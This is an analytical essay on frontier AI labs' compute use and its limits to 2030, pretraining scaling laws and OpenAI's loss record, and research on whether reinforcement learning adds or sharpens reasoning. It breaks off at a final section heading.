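Epoch AI's explanation is that labs had been using about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. Around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made extra compute after pretraining far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that would once have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training could reach the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training. The tenfold saving is a rough figure from limited data and varies by benchmark.

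Epoch AI gives mostly commercial reasons for why OpenAI did not apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Doing so would have required more experiments and training tasks than OpenAI had time for, while Anthropic was beating it at coding and the public had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. Even as the final training run shrank, OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

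Anthropic's training runs are smaller than most outsiders assumed. On 4 December, Kaplan disclosed that most of its 2026 models were trained with under 10²⁶ FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that this figure includes RL.

By the method above, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 33,000 chips for 100 days, which is less than 3% of the chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025. RL uses less of each chip's peak speed than pretraining does (Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20%), so the run may need several times as many chips. Even 100,000 chips would be less than a tenth of Anthropic's total.

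However, McCandlish's statement covers only "most of the Claude models we released this year", including some that advanced the frontier. The LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that this is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more. If so, the disclosure describes the typical Claude model and is little evidence about the largest ones, where the case for large runs is strongest. Some of the smaller models may also have learned from larger ones, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet reportedly did.

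In early 2025, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick, whom the blogger Willison quotes, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger. Some may well be, but most of the 2026 models still stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP.

McCandlish concludes that compute tracks frontier progress less closely than people had thought. According to another ITHome report, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, he credits much of the recent gain to better algorithms but also calls compute an important foundation for R&D. Both can be true if labs use most of their compute to find better algorithms. In that case, the defence of a new data centre should be based on how much research it makes possible, since the size of the models it trains may hardly change.

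It also raises a problem for premise 4. Denain and Wu note that when most of the spending goes to exploration, a competitor who learns what worked can repeat it for a fraction of the cost. The first lab to reach an ability may therefore need far more compute than the second.

### What the labs say it is for

OpenAI comes closest to stating premise 1. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki supports his account, in which the large computer comes first, with a list of what successive models produced: coherent paragraphs, fluent conversation, productive chains of thought and, most recently, transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. He presents these as results that nobody could have predicted from the loss beforehand. On that account, a lab can hardly buy compute to get one particular ability, because it is buying a better predictor and finds out only afterwards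 what the predictor can do.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, interprets the core business plan in Anthropic's prospectus as "closing the loop", which means having AI systems build their successors. In his reading, Anthropic also warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. He is a critic of the company's approach to risk, but the company's own figures are consistent with his interpretation. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its R&D, up from almost nothing in January, and that more than 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering at any one time, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Safety monitoring took 6 to 12% of computing resources, depending on the type of research.

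These agents run on trained models, as customers' agents do, so running them is inference, but their cost is counted as R&D. Part of the "at least 66%" is therefore inference, and that share is likely to grow as agents take over more of the work.

Automating AI research is in one way a pursuit of high-level reasoning, since designing an experiment and working out why it failed are among the harder things people do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, from research, and most of the reasoning that matters here is in research. But the reasoning is then a means of making the next model, so whether it's worth having depends on what that model is for, which can't always be building the one after it.

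How the other companies use their chips is more informative than their general statements of purpose. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes business customers' use of Gemini and chips rented to other companies. The other half goes to DeepMind and to uses such as recommender systems. By outside estimates, Meta split its compute about equally between frontier AI and recommender systems in mid-2025, before Mark Zuckerberg promised his new lab "industry-leading levels of compute".

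SpaceXAI built Colossus 1 in Memphis to train its own models, but in 2026 it rented the entire site to Anthropic, a direct competitor. The companies have since enlarged the deal, and Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered.

Revenue and competition also give labs a reason to improve reasoning. Customers pay for models that can reason through a long programming task, and a lab that falls behind on such tasks loses them. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) quotes an interview in which Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, speaks of training and serving models as one large upfront cost. Premise 1 is true if it means that better reasoning is one of the main things the labs are paying for. If it means that reasoning explains the scale of the building, it is false for the capacity that serves users and unproven for the rest, because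 a company racing its competitors would have bought much of the same hardware anyway.

### Limits on growth to 2030

OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, but the company expects slower growth. Its internal forecast is for a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, which Epoch AI takes to mean growth of around 2.5 times a year. Continued tripling would bring capacity to about 460 GW by the end of 2030, the output of some 460 large reactors. Even growth of 2.5 times a year would bring it to about 185 GW, so growth has to slow a good deal further within a few years.

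Grid connections are one constraint. A gigawatt site may need new transmission lines and power stations as well as the connection, and regulators have not settled who pays. In June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its own data centres need and to use less power during peak demand. It is still working out what to do about the large amount of capacity it leases in existing data centres.

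The supply of chips will also limit the labs, though they still have some room to grow. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year and passes 80% within five years. By then other users have little compute left for the labs to take over, so the labs' growth depends on how fast factories can make new chips.

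Capital is probably the hardest limit. Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world GDP. Once the labs have used up their room to grow, sustaining fourfold growth would require this investment to more than double every year, even as chips get cheaper. If it doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030 and total $15 trillion over the four years. Goldman Sachs expects $7.6 trillion over the six years from 2026 to 2031. Epoch AI concludes that the recent pace can continue only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

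Individual labs could run into trouble sooner. Tom's Hardware puts the total value of the deals named in Anthropic's prospectus at about $800 billion, some of it optional, and calculates that the five largest will cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. It grew 45% from the previous quarter, much more slowly than before. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* notes that the company had more cash in June than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, but still needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its promised spending.

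Anthropic must pay for much of this capacity whether or not it uses it. Its commitments include at least $110 billion to Amazon, running to 2036, and at least $114.5 billion to Google, running to 2033. If larger training runs stop producing worthwhile gains in 2028, the chips will still arrive, and the company will have a strong incentive to find other uses for them.

A slowdown in chip purchases would not stop research. If investment stayed flat, the labs' stock of chips would still grow for years as new ones arrived, and each generation would be faster than the last. The labs could also move chips from serving customers to R&D, but they would lose revenue that pays for the chips.

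## What more pretraining compute does to a model's reasoning

More pretraining compute lowers a model's loss so regularly that researchers can predict the loss of a large run from a series of small ones. Loss measures only how well a model predicts text, so a lower loss does not by itself show that the model reasons better. People who see a connection rely on a theoretical argument that predicting text well eventually requires reasoning, and on OpenAI's record of what its models could do at each level of loss.

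### The scaling laws

Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, was the first author of the 2020 paper that made scaling laws famous. He and his colleagues found that loss was roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, provided each model was the best size for its budget. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, the team that trained Chinchilla, published a formula with separate terms for model size and data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* uses it as the starting point for measuring how fast training methods improve:

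L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss per token.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited data.
- A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs.

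The formula describes dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. DeepMind estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. With those values, increasing the parameters tenfold cuts the model-size term by 54% but leaves the data term unchanged. A lab that enlarges its model without adding training text soon gains very little.

Loss falls slowly as compute grows. If the reducible loss, the part above E, falls with an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies it by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A hundred times the compute cuts it by 21%, and halving it takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times.

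That figure depends heavily on the exponent. The 2020 formula had no separate term for the loss that no model can remove, so its exponent of 0.05 describes the whole loss. DeepMind's formula, with compute divided well between parameters and data, gives an exponent of about 0.15 for the reducible part. Ten times the compute then cuts the reducible loss by about 30%, and halving that loss takes about 90 times the compute. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates they have, a 90-fold increase takes less than three years and a millionfold increase almost nine. With either exponent, each further cut by the same percentage takes many times as much compute as the one before.

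Scaling laws describe how loss changes with scale but don't explain why. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, using models with 14 million to 472 million parameters. Early in training, the improvement in loss suddenly slowed. They traced this mostly to conflict between examples, in which an adjustment that improves predictions for some tokens worsens them for others. During the slowdown, the share of changes in individual tokens' loss that cancelled out rose from about 50% to 95%. At 95%, every 100 units of change include 52.5 units of decreases and 47.5 units of increases, so the net improvement is only 5 units.

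This affects larger models less. Mircea and colleagues found that each doubling of training length after the slowdown lowered the loss by about 0.9% in the smallest model and about 3.6% in OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They suggest that researchers might reduce the conflict directly, without making the model larger. This is only a proposal so far, but if it worked at the frontier, it would weaken premise 4, that the reasoning needs the compute.

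Better methods and data can provide some of the same gains as scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* accounts for this by replacing N and D with an "effective" model size and an "effective" amount of data, which grow exponentially from year to year. If effective size grows by 50% a year, for example, a 10-billion-parameter model built with the methods of two years later performs like a 22.5-billion-parameter model built with the old ones. A chart of loss against time therefore reflects both compute and everything else the lab has improved, including its data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found that data mattered more than model design in small-scale experiments. A larger model also doesn't always predict text better. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* (Taylor and McCoy) found that Llama Scout, a Meta model, does so substantially worse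 than models with far fewer active parameters.

### Why good prediction might require reasoning

A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a program can store each token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/1000 takes about ten, so better predictions make the compressed file smaller. To unpack the file, someone runs the same model again and uses the stored bits to correct its predictions.

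Suppose the training text contains many multiplications of one three-digit number by another. There are 810,000 such pairs. A model could memorise the products, but that would use many of its parameters, and it would still fail on any pair missing from its training data. A general procedure for multiplying needs fewer parameters and works for every pair. Because the training text is much larger than the model, learning a procedure will often lower the loss more than memorising a list would. The small models that learnt to carry when adding three-digit numbers are a simple example.

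The same argument applies to harder material. A model that can find the bug in a program is more likely to predict the line that fixes it. Likewise, knowing what follows from the first ten lines of a proof helps it predict the eleventh.

Human ability does not set an upper limit on the reasoning a model can learn from predicting text. A scientist writing a lab report reads the result off an instrument, but a model predicting that result has only the description of the experiment to go on. Predicting it well can take a better understanding of the physics than the scientist needed to write it down.

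I find this a good argument that reasoning helps with prediction.

Any particular fall in a model's loss on code may not have come from reasoning. Most tokens in a program are brackets, indentation and repeated variable names, and a model can predict them better by learning programmers' habits. Few tokens take real thought, so they have little weight in the average loss.

Finished text also leaves out most of the thinking behind it. A mathematician may spend a week on failed attempts before finding the key step of a proof, then publish only that step. During pretraining, the model has to predict the step with the fixed amount of calculation it does for each token. A chain of thought lets it do more calculation when it answers questions, but pretraining loss doesn't measure how well it uses the extra calculation.

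Pachocki treats the link between compression and intelligence as established. His post for OpenAI supports it with the history of the company's models and offers no theoretical argument, so his case depends heavily on that history.

### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI measures all its base models on the same test set, which comes from its own code. The table includes the figures in Pachocki's post, figures for four other OpenAI models from Kaplan's reply (as reported by ITHome), and a Microsoft result that thezvi quotes. The last two columns convert each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token and the space needed to store 1,000 tokens of code.

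| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Bits per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | 1,428 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | 1,313 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | about 0.904 | 40% | 1,304 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% | 1,301 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% | 1,264 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% | 1,182 |
| First OpenAI model with groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% | 1,096 |
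| Where OpenAI expects further abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | 981 to 1,010 |

Loss fell by 0.15 between GPT-4 and the model that produced the mathematics, which means the typical probability of the correct token rose from 40% to 47% and the compressed code shrank by about a sixth. That seems like a modest gain for a model that went on to solve open problems.

But an average can hide large changes. If the gain is spread evenly, every token becomes about 16% more likely, and the model is slightly better at everything. The average would also fall to 0.76 if 970 of every 1,000 tokens kept the same probability and the other 30 each became 148 times as likely, going for example from 0.5% to 74%. In that case, the model would have learnt to predict things that the old model almost always got wrong.

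This is why people can't use a scaling law for loss to predict which abilities will appear. The classic case is GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples. Nobody could have predicted it from even a perfect forecast of the model's perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard test text. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, a commenter quotes the complaint that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with that score.

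Loss is still useful for comparing base models. Kaplan argues against relying on loss alone to limit development, but calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. It is much less useful for comparing finished models, since o3 has almost the same loss as GPT-4o but is far more capable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on the dangers of AI, objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and Pachocki agrees. Naming the next window doesn't answer the objection, because without a list of expected abilities, almost any impressive new one would seem to confirm the forecast. For a real test, forecasters would have to name the problems in advance and state how often current models fail on them.

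The forecast is also hard to refute because no one knows the floor. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly near the floor, with each small reduction bringing a larger leap in intelligence. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes more than a third of the reducible loss if the floor is 0.6, but only 13% if it is 0.3. The last part of the reducible loss may well come from hard reasoning, but it could also come from arbitrary details, such as which of two equally good names a programmer chose. Without an estimate of the floor, a lab whose loss was falling disappointingly slowly could interpret this as a sign that a leap was near.

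Even if the thresholds are real, lower loss may not have caused the new abilities. As thezvi points out, everything about the models tends to improve at once. Between GPT-4 and the 0.76 model, OpenAI also developed its reasoning models, with more RL and longer chains of thought. To isolate the effect of pretraining, a lab could give base models at 0.90 and 0.76 the same later training, tools and inference compute, then test them on the same open problems. Pachocki says that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year and that the groundbreaking results began after it moved to the 0.76 model. That timing fits premise 3, that scale produces qualitatively new reasoning, but it is much weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

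### The acceleration in 2026

OpenAI's loss began falling faster in February 2026, according to an analysis by Cotra and Denain for METR. They fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5 and leaving out an unreleased internal model. The fitted loss falls by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast.

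Under a scaling law, steady growth in compute would cut the reducible loss by the same percentage each year, so the yearly fall would get smaller as the loss shrank. For the fall to speed up, effective compute has to grow faster than before, through more compute, better methods or better data.

A fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.76 takes about three times the effective compute if the exponent is 0.15 and the floor is zero, but about 5,500 times if the exponent is 0.05 and the floor is 0.5. An outsider who knows neither the exponent nor the floor for OpenAI's code therefore can't work out the size of the training run from the loss alone.

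The sevenfold figure also depends on how one fits the earlier trend. METR has since given a range of four to ten times for different fits, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss did not fall steadily before 2026. It fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and then, apart from GPT-4.5, barely changed until GPT-5.3.

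A change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, may have hidden some of the improvement in those years. OpenAI changed tokenizers with GPT-4o, and thezvi notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for the change. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more of the text and is harder to predict. A model with GPT-4's skill would then score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. The published difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o is less than 0.01, but in this example the real improvement would be about 0.05.

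Correcting for such an effect would make the earlier decline steeper and the acceleration smaller. It would not remove the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggests that labs report bits per byte. This would avoid the problem because the number of bytes in a file doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

The test set is also small, as OpenAI admits, and contains only the company's own code. The small size matters less for comparing models than for the absolute figures, because every model is tested on the same tokens, and an unusually hard file raises the loss for all of them. Testing only on code is a more serious problem, because a lab that trains on more and better code could lower this loss quickly without improving as much at mathematics or ordinary prose. Pachocki warns that code prediction is a poor guide to the abilities of GPT-2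 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on.

Results from Microsoft and Anthropic make it less likely that the fall is specific to OpenAI's test. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base on the same test set with the same tokenizer and got a loss of 0.819, which Suleyman says is in the same range as that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. So a company with its own training programme can get well below GPT-4.5's loss on OpenAI's code. Anthropic's loss, measured on different data, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, although Techkoll reports that METR finds the change less clear than OpenAI's.

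Toby Ord, who proposed the constant failure rate for AI agents, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement, which thezvi considers possible but unlikely. Anthropic's curve is some evidence against this, since an artefact of OpenAI's test set or tokenizer would not show up in another company's data. The best check would be for OpenAI to publish the same 13 models' losses, in bits per byte, on a larger and more varied set of texts.

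If the acceleration is real, it may not last. OpenAI attributes it to research and compute and, to a lesser extent, automation, although AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. gw thinks most of the acceleration is catch-up after two years of delay and argues that METR should have included this explanation in its report. The timing fits this explanation. A model internally named Spud appeared around March 2026, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later, by gw's estimate. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so OpenAI would have had enough time to use the idle compute in one or more larger runs.

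The difference between the two companies supports gw. METR thinks this difference may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling, which would have left OpenAI with more to catch up on. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the 0.76 model in 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by an average of only about 0.04 a year, roughly a quarter of the recent rate.

Compute still matters in the catch-up account, since idle compute is part of the explanation. But if that account is right, the pace should drop once OpenAI has used up its backlog. OpenAI would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at 0.156 a year, compared with about a year and a half at the long-run average. The pace might hold up even without a backlog if, as Pachocki suggests they could, AI systems produce a burst of new pretraining methods as soon as 2027.

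If lower loss drives ability, measures of ability should also have started rising faster in 2026. According to Techkoll, METR sees no such change in either the ECI or its own equivalent, the METR Capability Index. The ECI did begin to rise faster with the first reasoning models in 2024, but OpenAI's loss was almost flat then.

In a research note of 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest a possible explanation. Models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for instance in a long chain of thought. Improving at this can raise benchmark scores with little change in the loss, and the balance between lower loss and better use of output tokens has varied among OpenAI's models over time. The researchers suggest that better use of output tokens could have driven most of the gains in 2024 and 2025, and pretraining could have contributed more in 2026,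 keeping the overall rate of progress about the same.

If they are right, the sevenfold acceleration in loss greatly overstates how much faster the models' reasoning improved in 2026, and pretraining compute is only one of at least two ways to improve reasoning.

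## Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability or brings out what is there

Pretraining alone doesn't explain the reasoning models, which appeared while OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat. Except for GPT-4.5, thezvi credits the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to post-training. RL was the main addition to post-training in that period.

RL may have taught the models to reason in ways they couldn't before, or it may have made them use more reliably what they had already learnt in pretraining. The answer affects premise 4, that the reasoning needs the compute, because it determines what a lab needs the compute for. If RL only brings out existing abilities, a lab that wants better reasoning eventually needs a better base model. If RL adds abilities, the lab could keep the same base model and use its compute to have the model attempt problems and to check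 the answers.

Pachocki describes a lab as drawing out what pretraining has already put into the model, which favours the view that reinforcement learning brings out existing ability. But he adds in his post for OpenAI that newer methods can blur the line between training stages.

### How a batch of attempts changes the model

Much of the open research on RL with verifiable rewards uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024. One training step goes like this:

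1. The model writes a group of separate answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16.
2. An automatic check gives each answer a reward r, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm scores each answer against its own group: advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

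Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is +2.65, so training reinforces a rare correct answer more strongly than a common one.

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a model makes a mistake, notices it and still reaches the right result, GRPO rewards the mistake along with the correction, as *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out. The method still works because, over many groups of answers, useful steps appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones.

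If all eight answers are wrong, the mean and every advantage are 0, so the problem contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this a zero-advantage group. They note that the problems a model most needs to learn from are the most likely to produce one.

More compute helps only up to a point. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, 28% of groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one correct answer. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 625 will. The lab can sample more answers, but each time the success rate falls tenfold, it needs about ten times as many attempts to keep the same chance of a correct answer.

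Practice on easier problems may raise a model's success rate on a harder type from one in a million to one in a hundred, and the model can then learn from the harder type directly through RL. Much of the dispute over RL is about how often this happens.

### Equal loss, unequal scores

The best public evidence that later training matters at the frontier comes from the article in which Kaplan compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's own capability index, the AECI. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article. IT之家 gives the same AECI scores, with some rounding.

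| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The losses are comparable only within each company because the two companies measure them on different data and in different units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration.

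From GPT-4o to o3, new methods in later training raised the score by 22 points with almost no change in loss. That is slightly more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two models used to set the scale of the public index. GPT-4.5, which had better pretraining but not the new methods, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and its loss was 0.028 lower.

The comparison doesn't isolate RL, though. Unlike GPT-4o, o1 and o3 write long chains of thought before they answer, so part of the 22 points comes from extra compute at answer time. OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which made the larger of the two jumps in its line, was likewise Anthropic's first model with an option to reason at length.

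In Anthropic's 2026 models, lower loss again went with higher capability. Fable 5 had a loss of 0.250 and scored 169.9, while an unreleased model from November had a loss of 0.225 and scored 186.3. But loss doesn't determine the score by itself. 机器之心 lists an internal model from August with a loss of 0.238 and a score of 175.8, while Opus 5.5 had a higher loss, 0.243, and still scored higher, at 177.4.

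None of these scores can show whether the reasoning was new or only more reliable, because the benchmarks mostly count single attempts.

### Pass@k, and what it can detect

To distinguish a new ability from better reliability, researchers compare a model before and after RL, giving each version many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The benchmark score is the average over all its problems.

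Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems with probability 0.02. After RL, it solves seven of them with probability 0.8 and never solves the other three.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 56% |
| 10 | 18% | 70% |
| 60 | 70% | 70% |
| 256 | 99% | 70% |

A customer who gets one answer would much prefer the RL model. But beyond 60 attempts, the base model solves more of the problems, because RL has concentrated the RL model on a few approaches and three of the problems needed others. People call this sharpening. If RL had instead raised pass@256 above the base model's, it would have let the model solve new problems, which people call expanding the reasoning boundary.

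The measure has a weakness that favours the base model. Most of these studies use AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. On such a question, 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time. A base model's guesses are better than random, so some of its successes at large k may rest on bad reasoning. Cai and colleagues cite work that checks the reasoning as well as the answer and gives results more favourable to RL.

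### The case for sharpening

Yang Yue and colleagues started the current dispute in 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They sampled many answers from open base models and from versions of the same models trained with reinforcement learning (RL). The RL versions solved more problems when allowed a few attempts at each, but the base models solved more when allowed many. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The base models also already gave high probability to the RL versions' answers.

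If sharpening is all that RL does, the same result should be possible without training. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They drew answers from the base model's distribution after raising each answer's probability to the fourth power, so an answer that was four times as likely as another became 256 times as likely. Computing this exactly would mean scoring every possible answer, so their algorithm approximates it. It picks a random point in a draft, rewrites everything after that point, and keeps or rejects the new version according to how likely it is under the base model.

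On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with this sampling method and 78.5% after RL with GRPO. The method achieved 87% of the gain from RL, using about nine times as many tokens per answer. On HumanEval, a programming test outside the RL training, it scored 57.3%, compared with 53.7% for the RL model. It also kept the base model's pass@k at large k, where the RL model scored lower.

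Some of these comparisons overstate the sampling method's advantage. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model favour its likelier tokens at each step, was enough on its own to raise the same model's MATH500 score to 69.0%. On another small model, Phi-3.5-mini, GRPO barely improved the MATH500 score and cut the HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%. Outperforming an RL run that made the model worse at programming is little evidence of what good RL can do.

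A study of a model's internal activity also suggests that RL brings out abilities the model already has. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, and followed the same features through RL on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. RL mostly strengthened features for formatting, such as breaks between reasoning steps and the markers around an answer. About 86% of this strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

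Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features to the base model by hand. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the RL model. The share correct in any format changed much less. So a large part of the early gain came from the model learning to put its answer where the grader could find it. Other researchers have improved some models' scores with random rewards, which cannot teach a model what is correct.

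Du and colleagues also took 29 school maths problems that a related model failed before RL but solved after it, and gave the base model 64 attempts at each. The base model solved all 29, which was expected because it already solved them 23.5% of the time on a single attempt. The test shows that RL made the model more reliable on easy problems, but not how RL affects performance on problems at the edge of the model's ability.

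### The case for expansion

Researchers on the opposing side argue that earlier RL runs were too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model beat its starting model across a range of k, including on some tasks where the starting model failed at every attempt. But the starting model had already learnt from the written reasoning of DeepSeek's much larger R1, so the result shows that RL can take a model beyond its starting point, not that it can take one beyond what plain pretraining supplies.

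Du and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind. When they restarted their run from an apparent plateau and continued for 2,000 steps, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, a gain that better formatting can't explain.

Yao and colleagues offer a theory of why short and long training runs differ. Suppose a model can start a problem in three ways. It picks method A 50% of the time, with a 60% success rate; method B 49% of the time, with a 10% success rate; and method C only 1% of the time, with a 95% success rate. Training's expected push towards a method is proportional to how often the model picks it, multiplied by the method's success rate minus the model's average. At the start, that average is about 36%, so A gets about 20 times the push that C gets.

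Now suppose training has brought A to 98%, with B and C at 1% each. The average has risen to about 60%, so A is barely above average and its push has almost vanished. C is still 35 points above the average and now gets more than twice A's push. If training stops before this point, the model will have narrowed to a decent method, but with further training the best method can take over.

This account explains both sets of results, but it works only if the model sometimes picks C. If the probability of C starts at one in a billion, no practical training run will sample it. Yao and colleagues accept a definition under which RL expands the boundary once it raises the probability of a correct choice above about 1/k. That fits the definition of a new ability used here. Without such a threshold, "already in the base model" would cover everything the model could write, because a language model gives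 almost every string of tokens some tiny probability.

Cai and colleagues tried to overcome the lack of signal RL gets from some problems. They gave each model 256 attempts at each training problem to find those near or beyond its limit. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 of these, and the researchers trained the model first on the solutions and then with GRPO. They did this three times for each of five open models. The table shows pass@256, averaged over two years of AIME and MATH500.

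| Model | Base | Plain RL | With teacher's solutions and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |

On average, plain RL lowered pass@256 by half a point and the full method raised it by 9.8 points. But the effect of plain RL, which used no teacher, varied widely between models. It lowered Llama's score by 15 points and raised Qwen3-8B's by 14. Whether RL narrows or widens what a model can solve seems to depend heavily on the model, and a study of one or two models could easily have found either effect.

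The larger gain doesn't show what RL can do alone, because the teacher's solutions brought in reasoning from outside the model. Some of the baselines also look too low. The last model in the table solved no AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt, although DeepSeek reported 86% for it at release. The test probably cut off its long answers, in which case part of the improvement may come from learning to finish within the length limit.

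### Four tokens in a hundred

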